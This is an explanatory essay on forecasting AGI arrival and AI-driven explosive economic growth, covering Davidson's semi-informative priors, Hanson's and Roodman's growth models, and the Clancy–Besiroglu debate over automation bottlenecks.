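Forecasters have only two great economic transitions to study, but scientists have pursued many ambitious goals, and we know how long some took. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses such cases to estimate the chance that researchers will develop AGI by the end of 2036. Its definition of AGI also requires the programs to cost no more than a human doing the same work. Davidson chose 2036 to allow comparison with Karnofsky's forecast, although Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI rather than AGI.

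Davidson imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Each year this person learned how much effort researchers had put in and whether they had built AGI, but nothing about what their programs could do. Davidson asked what that person should have believed in 2021 about the chance of AGI. He offered the answer as a starting point that other evidence could raise or lower.

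### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident after three days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the person had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

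For AGI, each year is a trial, and the 64 years to the end of 2020 were all failures. The chance of success in 2021 is therefore 1/66, and the chance of failure is 65/66. If that year fails, the chance of failure in the next is 66/67, and so on. To get the chance of sixteen more failures, multiply the yearly chances:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

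This estimate is too high because the rule is too optimistic about the first year. Someone who applied it at Dartmouth in 1956, with no trials yet, would have put the probability of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Sixty-four failures reduce this early optimism but don't remove it. The rule counts only past failures as a reason for doubt, but a sensible person in 1956 would also have expected the problem to be hard.

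The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 99% if a trial lasts a month and 83% if it lasts two years.

### A more general formula

Davidson kept Laplace's idea of repeated trials but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failure.
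- The number of virtual successes, v, determines how firmly the forecaster holds to f as failures accumulate.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial could be a year, or a given increase in research or computing.

After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

The forecaster starts as if she had already seen v successes in v/f trials, a success rate of f. Each real failure adds one trial and no success. Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is 1/2 and v is 1. In statistical terms, her beliefs about the unknown chance of success follow a beta distribution with parameters v and v/f − v, and each failure adds one to the second parameter.

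Suppose f is 1/100 and fifty trials have failed. If v is 0.1, the chance of success on the next trial drops to 1/600. Davidson thought this drop much too large, because fifty failures are not surprising when the chance each time is only 1%. If v is 10, the chance drops only to 1/105, which he thought too small a change. He preferred values of v from 0.5 to 1. A v of 1 gives a chance of 1/150 and makes f easy to interpret. For example, if f is 1/300, there is a 50% chance of success within the first 299 trials.

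In his central case for yearly trials, f is 1/300, v is 1 and the count starts in 1956. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

The 64 failures lower the probability surprisingly little. Without them, the same inputs would give about 5% for a sixteen-year period. Davidson's calculation gives only limited support to the argument, which people sometimes make, that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed at it for so long. Those failures can rule out great confidence that AGI is near, but they can't bring the probability down to 1%. A forecaster who gives a figure that low must have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

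If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calculation can be repeated with 70 failures. The chance for 2027 is then 1/370, and the chance for the ten years to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. This is lower than the earlier 4.2% almost entirely because ten years remain instead of sixteen. The calculation ignores what AI researchers achieved in the meantime and the growth in their numbers and computing power. It also requires a definition of AGI strict enough to exclude existing systems, since Jensen Huang, for one, says AGI has already arrived.

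### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and Davidson used four reference classes to narrow it down. The last column below shows what each value implies when v is 1, trials are years and the count starts in 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goals of a serious scientific field | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
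| Major technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 9%, or below 4% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson considered the goals of scientific fields the most informative class. He listed 11 such goals that researchers had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. He thought it unreasonable to give AGI research less than a 3% chance of success in its first century, because most experts regard AGI as possible in principle and well-funded organisations are trying to build it. That 3% chance gives the lower bound of 1/3000. A 25% chance in the first century corresponds to 1/300, and a 50% chance in the first fifty years to 1/50.

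The list contains only successes, which makes research look easier than it is. Davidson tried to allow for this in his cautious estimate, but he had no count of the goals researchers failed to reach, so the size of the allowance is a guess. This matters because his final choice of f is the same as the cautious estimate.

Estimates for AGI can be checked against the other technologies people were trying to build in 2020. A reader of the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to technologies with similar reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. If each had a good chance of arriving soon, we should expect many of them to arrive soon. Davidson supposed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in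 ten years, which gave him the upper bound of 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 instead gave him 1/300. He put little trust in either number.

For developments that transformed society, he assumed that there had been two and that the chance of another in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives a chance of 1/130 a year, or about 7% a decade. Estimates based on the same few events give 5% if they count doublings of the economy and 11% if they count years of human life. The 7% is an upper bound for AGI because AGI is only one of the developments that could transform society. However, if AGI would change more than farming or industry did, this class of developments may contain no comparable case.

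The best data concern mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved notable conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. Davidson gave conjectures the least weight of his reference classes because he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI.

He combined the classes by judgment and chose a range for f of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300 or perhaps a little more. He called all the arguments fairly weak and said someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. A factor of three in either direction would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.6% and 9%.

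The start date matters less, unless it is very early. With f at 1/100, moving the start to 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, raises the chance from 9% to 12%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance to 0.2%, but this calculation, like the calendar clock, counts ancient and modern years equally. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance was 4% to 5%.

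### Counting research and computing

Counting each calendar year as one trial ignores how many people are working on AI. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He used a percentage because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires. If each researcher-year counted as a trial, the field's rapid growth would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years.

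His estimate of f came from ordinary research fields, so he adjusted for the faster growth of AI research. The number of American researchers grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. For AI he assumed 11%, based on the growth in published papers. At those rates, each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%.

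He also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop any AI system. This definition requires a way to convert research into an equivalent amount of computation. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings. Davidson estimated that total research effort had doubled once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

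His central estimate with compute trials is 15%, an average of the results from several methods. Some of these methods use guesses about the amount of computation in a human brain or in all of animal evolution. He acknowledged that these guesses didn't fully fit the exercise, which was supposed to ignore how anyone might build AGI.

| Definition of a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, starting in 2000 |
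|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall forecast, Davidson chose a starting weight for each version by intuition and reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then used Bayes' rule to update the weights, given that AGI had not been developed by 2020.

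| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 1956 | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

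The low and high columns each combine several choices that push the estimate in the same direction, and Davidson considered both quite extreme. The central estimate rises only from 8% by 2036 to 20% by 2100, partly because he assumed that research would grow more slowly after 2036 and that spending on the largest systems would stop growing.

### Compute since 2020

The compute estimates depend on a forecast that is already partly out of date. In 2020 the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson assumed the price of compute would fall 100-fold by 2036 and tried three levels of spending.

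| Assumption | Largest training run by 2036 | Compute compared with GPT-3 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $100 million | 2,200 times | 1.6-fold |
| Central | $1 billion | 22,000 times | 1.9-fold |
| Aggressive | $100 billion | 2.2 million times | 2.5-fold |

Spending on training reached Davidson's conservative level about thirteen years early. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Davidson had good reason to call the assumption conservative, since spending on the largest training runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018.

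GPT-4's training also passed one of his biological markers, the roughly 10²⁴ operations he estimated a human brain performs in its first thirty years. One version of his model gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses that many operations. Even at GPT-3's prices, $100 million would buy more than six times that number.

In the model, past growth in compute lowers the chance of AGI by adding failed trials, while future growth raises it by adding trials still to come. Davidson counts a tenfold increase in compute as about 11 ordinary years of research. The growth from the compute one dollar could buy in 1956 to the compute used for GPT-3 counts as about 193 years. Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, still without producing AGI, and that compute grows another 1,000-fold by 2036. Each increase counts as 33 ordinary years.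 With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 33/(299 + 193 + 33 + 33), or about 6%, compared with 2.6% when trials are calendar years.

There is good reason not to rely on compute trials alone. If training runs stopped growing, there would be no more trials and the estimated chance of AGI would be zero, even though researchers could still find better ways to use the same machines.

### Objections to the method

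One reader of the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, which explains Davidson's model, called the model useless. The reader saw no clear "first trial" in AI research, and no reason to use its chance of success to estimate the chances of later trials. Research does build on earlier work, and nobody could have developed AGI in 1957, however lucky they were.

Davidson accepted that the trials are unrealistic but replied that the forecast doesn't depend on them. A forecaster could instead directly state how likely AGI is after a given amount of effort. Stated this way, his central case for calendar years is a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of starting, 50% within 300 and 67% within 600.

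He also tried models in which AGI has several independent parts, each of unknown difficulty. These make success in the early decades much less likely. But when he kept the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%, a model with two parts gave 5.4% by 2036, slightly more than the original 4.2%. Because the total for the century is fixed, the probability removed from the early decades moves to later years, some of which are before 2036.

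This answer works only if the forecaster has no idea how many parts remain. Suppose she knows that three independent parts are still unsolved after 64 years. Even Laplace's generous rule gives each a 20% chance by 2036, so the chance of solving all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But the parts of AGI are probably not independent. If researchers had solved 997 parts out of 1,000, the last three would be no easier under this model than if they had solved none. Davidson left such counts out of his main estimate because they require a judgment about how far AI has come.

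The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Davidson's reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Davidson agreed that the choice was subjective and published an online tool so people could enter their own inputs. He argued that the method can distinguish AGI from alchemy, because alchemists started much earlier, few people work on the problem now, and alchemy should be given a higher probability of being impossible. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends heavily on judgments made before the formula is applied.

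Even so, with yearly trials, a start in 1956 and one virtual success, the formula can't give more than a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, whatever the value of f. Someone who believes the chance is 50% therefore needs to count trials differently, choose a later start or use evidence from outside the model.

The most important evidence outside the model is visible progress in AI. Davidson thought in 2021 that this evidence made AGI in the next few years less likely than his figures implied, because AI was far worse than people at tasks such as running a company or doing scientific research. His simplest correction was to assume that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowered his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

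Progress in AI can also raise the estimate. If a forecaster starts from 4.6% and thinks the advances since 2021 are ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, her estimate should rise to about 33%. The factor of ten is invented, but it shows how easily evidence about AI itself could outweigh the starting point. Davidson made a similar point about the next iPhone, saying that nobody should use a base rate to predict its release date once Apple has announced it. Evidence about AGI is much less conclusive than an announcement, so the starting point is still somewhat useful, mostly to people who distrust current measures of progress.

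### How his forecast compared with others

In January 2023 the research organisation Epoch AI compared the main forecasting models in *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023). The Epoch team thought Davidson's was the best outside-view model and Ajeya Cotra's the best inside-view model (Sevilla, 2023, *Literature review of TAI timelines*).

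The two models gave very different dates. Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2052. For Davidson's model, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives about an 11% chance by 2050 and a median later than 2100. Forecasts based on people's overall judgment tended to be closer to Cotra's or earlier, and Epoch AI cites a median of 2043 from the forecasting group Samotsvety.

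Part of the gap could arise because Davidson forecast AGI and Cotra forecast transformative AI, but their methods would disagree even about the same event. Cotra estimated how much compute a transformative system would need and when someone could afford it, so her model includes a date by which success becomes likely. Davidson deliberately left out any such date. His method therefore assigns a large probability to AGI taking centuries, which almost automatically produces a late median.

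Forecasts have since moved further apart. *Timelines to transformative AI*, a forum post that reviews surveys, models and individual predictions, finds that most gave transformative AI a 10% to 50% chance within 10 to 40 years, and that predicted dates had recently become earlier. Many of those predictions assume that more compute will keep producing more capable systems. In Davidson's calendar-year calculation, the probability of AGI by 2036 instead falls with each year that passes without AGI, because less time remains and the problem looks slightly harder.

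## Could AI speed up growth as the two revolutions did?

Unlike Davidson's trial-counting, which compares AGI with other research goals, some forecasts start from the economy. Growth sped up after farming and again after industrialisation, so these forecasters ask whether AI could speed it up a third time. Those who use the whole record of world output tend to expect explosive growth (above 30% a year) within a few decades, while those who use only the record since the late nineteenth century see little reason to expect it at all. To choose between these views, a forecaster needs to consider why growth sped up in the past, why it stopped speeding up, and whether AI would change that.

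### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson worked out his comparison between AI, farming and industry years before he argued about it with Yudkowsky. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), he took DeLong's preferred series for world output and replaced its oldest population figures with newer estimates, based partly on genetics. This gave him 54 data points between two million BC and AD 2000. He then tried to fit them with a small number of growth modes, which are long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace.

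In the simplest version, several economies grow side by side at their own constant rates, and world output is their sum. Suppose a farming economy doubles every 900 years, and an industrial economy a thousandth of its size doubles every 15. For decades industry hardly affects the total. After about 150 years it is as large as farming, and from then on it determines how fast world output grows. A simple sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt, so Hanson preferred a formula that lets the old and new economies support each other and needs only three growth modes.

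| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

If the next mode is faster than industry by either of these factors, the economy will double every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. At the slower rate, output would grow about six million-fold in a year. Hanson guessed when this might begin by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Depending on what he counted, this put the end of the industrial mode at 1976, 1996, 2067, 2075 or later. In the final version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

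The projection is only weakly supported, because it comes from two jumps and depends on the formula. With the simple sum, which needs a fourth mode to fit the data, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. Doubling every four years would mean growth of 19% a year, below Davidson's threshold.

Hanson also inferred the 6.3-year doubling time from his formula, since the world economy has never grown that fast. He explained the difference by saying that the world was still partway through a long transition. His formula implies that growth should have reached about 5.5% a year by 2020, on its way to more than 11%. But *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Hanson's data include DeLong's adjustment for new goods, which added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in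 the twentieth century, so the true gap is smaller. Still, growth has not risen as the formula implies it should.

Hanson tested both versions himself by refitting them to the data from before 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, very close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition forty years too late. He concluded that the method is better at estimating how fast a mode grows than when it arrives.

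### Growth that rises with population

Hanson read history as a series of steps. Growth could instead have accelerated continuously, as Karnofsky points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990, and assumed that output depends on technology (A), population (p) and a fixed amount of land. With the amount of land set to one:

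output = A × p^α

The exponent α is below one because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. The argument then has three steps:

1. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once. Technology therefore grows at a rate g × p, where g is the average person's inventiveness.
2. Better technology feeds more people. As in Malthus's theory, population rises until income falls back to subsistence, so it grows in proportion to technology, at 1/(1 − α) times the rate.
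3. Population growth is therefore g × p / (1 − α). If the population doubles, so does its growth rate.

The table below uses Kremer's figures to test the rule. The last column divides the growth rate by the population, so its values would be the same in every row if the rule held exactly.

| Starting year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
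| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The rule fits the period from AD 1000 to 1960 fairly well, leaving aside centuries of plague and war. The population growth rate rose tenfold, while the rate per billion people stayed in a narrow range. The rule fits earlier periods badly. Population grew more than twice as fast between 1000 and 500 BC as in the first two centuries AD, although the earlier population was less than a third as large. After the 1960s the rule fails in the other direction, because population kept rising while its growth rate fell.

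Kremer had a second kind of evidence. Rising seas after the last ice age cut some regions off from one another, so their people could not share inventions. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that Kremer compared five isolated regions and found that their ranking by population in 10,000 BC exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. An exact match would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the more populous regions may have had other advantages. Eurasia, for instance, seems to have had more domesticable plants and animals than Australia.

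### Roodman's date of 2047

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar idea to output. His series begins in 10,000 BC, with four million people producing $400 each, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Stripped of its random shocks, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is gross world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate. If B is one, growth doubles whenever output doubles, as in Kremer's rule for population. In a discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, Roodman gave his estimate of B as about 0.55.

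With B at 0.55, growth becomes 1.46 times as fast each time output doubles, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. Even an infinite number of these doublings would take only about 63 years in total, so output becomes infinite 63 years after the start. With any value of B above zero, output also becomes infinite in a finite time.

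Roodman added random shocks to the model, to represent events such as the Black Death, and ran it thousands of times. Starting from 10,000 BC, one simulated economy took off before 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. Starting from the actual level of output in 2019, half of the simulated economies became infinite by 2047, and 95% did so within 16 years of that date. Davidson used the model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30%, and got a median of 2043. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, an earlier analysis of population and economic data, put the critical date at 2052, plus or minus ten years.

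Nobody expects output to become infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model would eventually matter. When he added natural resources that the economy used up, his simulated economy grew explosively and then collapsed.

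The more serious problem is that the model fits the last two centuries badly. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given year and used it to predict the next figure. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was each time above the 90th percentile of the predictions, so the model was too slow for the Industrial Revolution. Since 1990 growth has been slower and steadier than predicted. The date of 2047 therefore depends on the economy returning to a curve it has already left. The narrow range around that date accounts for random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

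In a new version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) keeps the median of 2047 and presents it as an outside view. He contrasts it with the inside view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poor countries catch up with rich ones.

### Garfinkel's objection

Garfinkel spent a long time studying growth before industrialisation and came to doubt that one equation could describe it. In the discussion of his post, he called the economy of the last ten thousand years "really complex and heterogeneous". He thought Hanson's three modes were the neatest alternative to a smooth curve, but the alternative he found most likely was messier. In it, growth in each era followed no clear pattern but had a rough upper limit on its speed. On that view, a date like 2047 has no meaning, because output was never following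 a curve that leads there.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is exactly one, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity. He also asked how anyone could say that one pattern fits better than another without stating how large and how random the errors should be. But he conceded that growth might well have accelerated in episodes, and he thought there was a significant chance that those episodes were over. He also admitted that, with such poor data, we might learn no more from elaborate mathematics than from informal argument.

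The quality of the ancient figures matters more here than it did for measuring the two revolutions. To tell a smooth acceleration from two steps, a historian has to know whether growth was already rising between the revolutions, and scholars largely inferred the figures for those centuries. However, past steps don't rule out another one, and Hanson, who believed growth came in steps, made a more extreme forecast than Roodman did.

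### Where the data start

A forecaster can get either answer by choosing the starting date.

| Data | Pattern | Growth in output from 2019 to 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC | Growth rises as output rises | 6.8-fold |
| American output per person since 1870 | Steady growth of about 2% a year | 1.4-fold |

The upper row uses the smooth version of Roodman's curve. The rows measure different things, but adding population growth to the lower row would not come close to closing the gap between them.

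The starting date determines how many accelerations a series includes. A series that begins in 10,000 BC starts just before farming and includes two, while one that begins in 1870 starts after American growth had already reached its modern rate and includes none. Long series can also mislead when extrapolated. Davidson notes that world growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the next had shortened in proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and world growth would have reached 30% a year in the 1940s.

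Davidson gave the recent data more weight for forecasts of the near future and the longer record more weight for distant ones. This is sensible, but it barely changes a forecaster's initial estimate of the chance of explosive growth this century. To make more progress, forecasters need an explanation of growth that covers both periods.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson's explanation is that a feedback loop broke. For most of history, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. More output then made people richer instead of increasing their number.

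Growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising, but it didn't accelerate, because ideas were also getting harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed a version of Kremer's model that captures this. If each further improvement in technology takes more work than the last, technology settles at a growth rate of

n / (1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population and φ, which is below one, measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers to find more. With n at 1% and φ at 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. If the population stops growing, technological progress slows towards zero. So this theory accounts for the steady growth of the last century and expects it to fade. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady rise in incomes, and without a breakthrough in AI he expected growth to slow.

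Davidson examined whether growth levelled off only because research became much harder in the twentieth century. He found that, in several models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the harder research if populations had still risen with output, and that the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if research had stayed much easier. This supports his explanation, but only within models that already treat people and ideas as the source of growth, so it would not persuade historians who see institutions as the main cause.

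### AI workers in place of people

An economy can't raise more workers just by investing in them, but it could build more AI systems. If those systems did everything workers do, higher output would pay for more of them, they would produce more ideas, and the loop would close again. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, express this in a simple model:

output = A × K^β

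K is everything the economy can build, which now includes AI workers as well as machines. Doubling K directly multiplies output by 2^β. It also doubles the effort available for research, which one estimate for the United States implies would eventually multiply A by 2^0.32. Growth accelerates if the two effects together more than double output, which happens if β is above 0.68.

| Case | β | Effect on output of doubling what people can build |
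|---|---|---|
| Human workers still necessary | 0.3 | 1.5-fold, so growth fades |
| AI does all work, but land or other fixed inputs matter a great deal | 0.6 | 1.9-fold, so growth fades |
| AI does all work and nothing else is scarce | 1 | 2.5-fold, so growth accelerates |

The 0.3 in the top row is capital's usual share in production. The same formula therefore gives at most steady growth for the present economy and explosive growth for one run by AI.

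Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a knife edge. In the simplest growth models, returns slightly below one lead to ordinary finite growth, and returns slightly above one send output to infinity. This is true, and a good reason to ignore the prediction of infinite output. But once the models include research, β can fall from 1 to 0.68 before the acceleration disappears, a wide margin. Davidson also argues that most theories of constant growth themselves need some quantity to have exactly one value, so steady 2% growth for ever is harder to explain than growth that speeds up or slows down.

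Erdil and Besiroglu give a second argument that needs no new ideas at all. Suppose technology stands still and people simply build more AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if each AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that society invests. From an estimate of the computation done by a human brain, and 2023 hardware prices, they calculate a cost of about $15,000. Society would then need to invest 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. This assumes that AI software is as efficient as a brain. If AI workers cost $75,000 each, society would have to invest more than 60% of its output, and the argument would fail.

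Their third argument is that rapid automation could cause a large but temporary surge in growth. The size of the surge depends on how fast output rises. A tenfold increase from AI would mean average growth of 26% a year if it took ten years, but only 2.3% if it took a century, which would not look unusual on a chart.

They weigh nine objections to these arguments and find none decisive. The most serious, in their view, are regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy that people can't quickly increase, and the possibility that automation will be slow. They are less persuaded by the claim that consumers will insist on human-made goods, or by appeals to physical limits, since people who make those appeals rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against confidence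 in that figure because it relies on economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Bottlenecks

The economist Matt Clancy argued against explosive growth in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu. They agreed to assume that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

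Clancy relied on a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventing something takes many tasks and none can be skipped, so the slowest task limits the pace of the whole process. If machines take over half the tasks, people still have to do the other half, however fast the machines are. People freed from the automated tasks can help with the rest, so the whole process goes at most twice as fast. Automating 90% of the tasks makes it at most ten times as fast.

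The model also shows how automation can go on for a century without raising growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of tasks each year, which frees 1% of the workforce for the remaining tasks. If every task also takes 1% more work each year because ideas are getting harder to find, the two effects cancel and growth stays the same. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the twentieth century, when machines replaced dockworkers, factory hands and human calculators while American growth stayed near 2%. To raise growth, AI must either automate tasks much faster than before or automate all of them.

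Clancy doubted that it would do either soon, because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Most work involves physical objects. Crops take a season to grow, and patients take time to recover or die. Many jobs have left no data for a machine to learn from. People like to see live performers and may want human judges. Drugs and buildings need approval, and some intelligence goes into contests, such as advertising and lawsuits, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Clancy thought these bottlenecks would add up, though no single one would prevent explosive growth. He also expected the output of the industries AI did transform to become so cheap that it hardly counted in GDP.

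Besiroglu answered that each past invention automated a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around it, whereas one AI system could take over many tasks at once. Firms can also buy computing power far faster than they can train engineers. (He said that the computation used to train AI had grown 100 million-fold in a decade, although the six-month doubling time he gave implies one million-fold.) He thought that AI able to do three-quarters of all tasks could raise output tenfold or a hundredfold, because firms could run many copies of it and people could concentrate on the remaining quarter. A rich economy could also get around slow experiments by launching a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and by simulating many others.

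Clancy's argument about partial automation is the stronger one. The century of steady growth is evidence for it, and Besiroglu's answers about experiments and regulation are, as Clancy said, speculative. But that evidence has little bearing on complete automation, which has never happened. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether the last tasks will be automated within a few years of the others or generations later, and economic theory can't settle that.

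### From "if" to "how likely"

Most of these probabilities are conditional on sufficiently capable AI existing. To estimate the chance of explosive growth this century, a forecaster also has to judge how likely such AI is.

| | Capable AI this century | Explosive growth if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | Over 30% | Over 33% | Over 10% |
| Besiroglu, 2023 | About 80% | 65% | 52% |
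| Clancy, 2023, if he accepted Besiroglu's 80% | 80% | 10–20% | 8–16% |

Davidson's total is close to Clancy's, but for different reasons. Davidson doubted that capable enough AI would arrive, but was fairly open to the idea that it would greatly speed up growth, which is what Clancy doubted. News of more capable AI should therefore raise Davidson's total a lot, from over 10% to over 33% if he became certain that such AI would arrive by 2100. Clancy's total could not exceed 20% unless he changed his mind about bottlenecks.

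The figures in the table are less certain than they look. Davidson asked about growth of 30%, while Besiroglu and Clancy asked about roughly 20% sustained for a decade. Besiroglu ended the debate by saying that any answer from 25% to 75% would be reasonable for the conditional question.

### Signs that the loop is closing

In 2021 Davidson accepted that national statistics showed no sign of an approaching explosion, and took this as evidence against one in the next twenty years. Clancy remarked in 2023 that the enormous growth in computing had not yet affected economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's model suggests a more specific indicator, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which equals β in models of this type. That share is now about 30%, and it would have to rise above 68% for the loop to sustain itself. The model is crude and its exact threshold is unreliable, but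 an economy in which most income is still wages is probably far from the point where AI workers can fund their own multiplication.

Such a change could still come quickly. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's post imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two and goes almost unnoticed until it makes up a tenth of the total. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the AI sector made up slightly under 1% of American GDP in 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach a tenth in less than four years; doubling every two years would take about seven. But Hanson's work gives a reason to doubt that extrapolation. Many industries have grown much faster than the economy around them, and nearly all slowed down when they ran into its limits.

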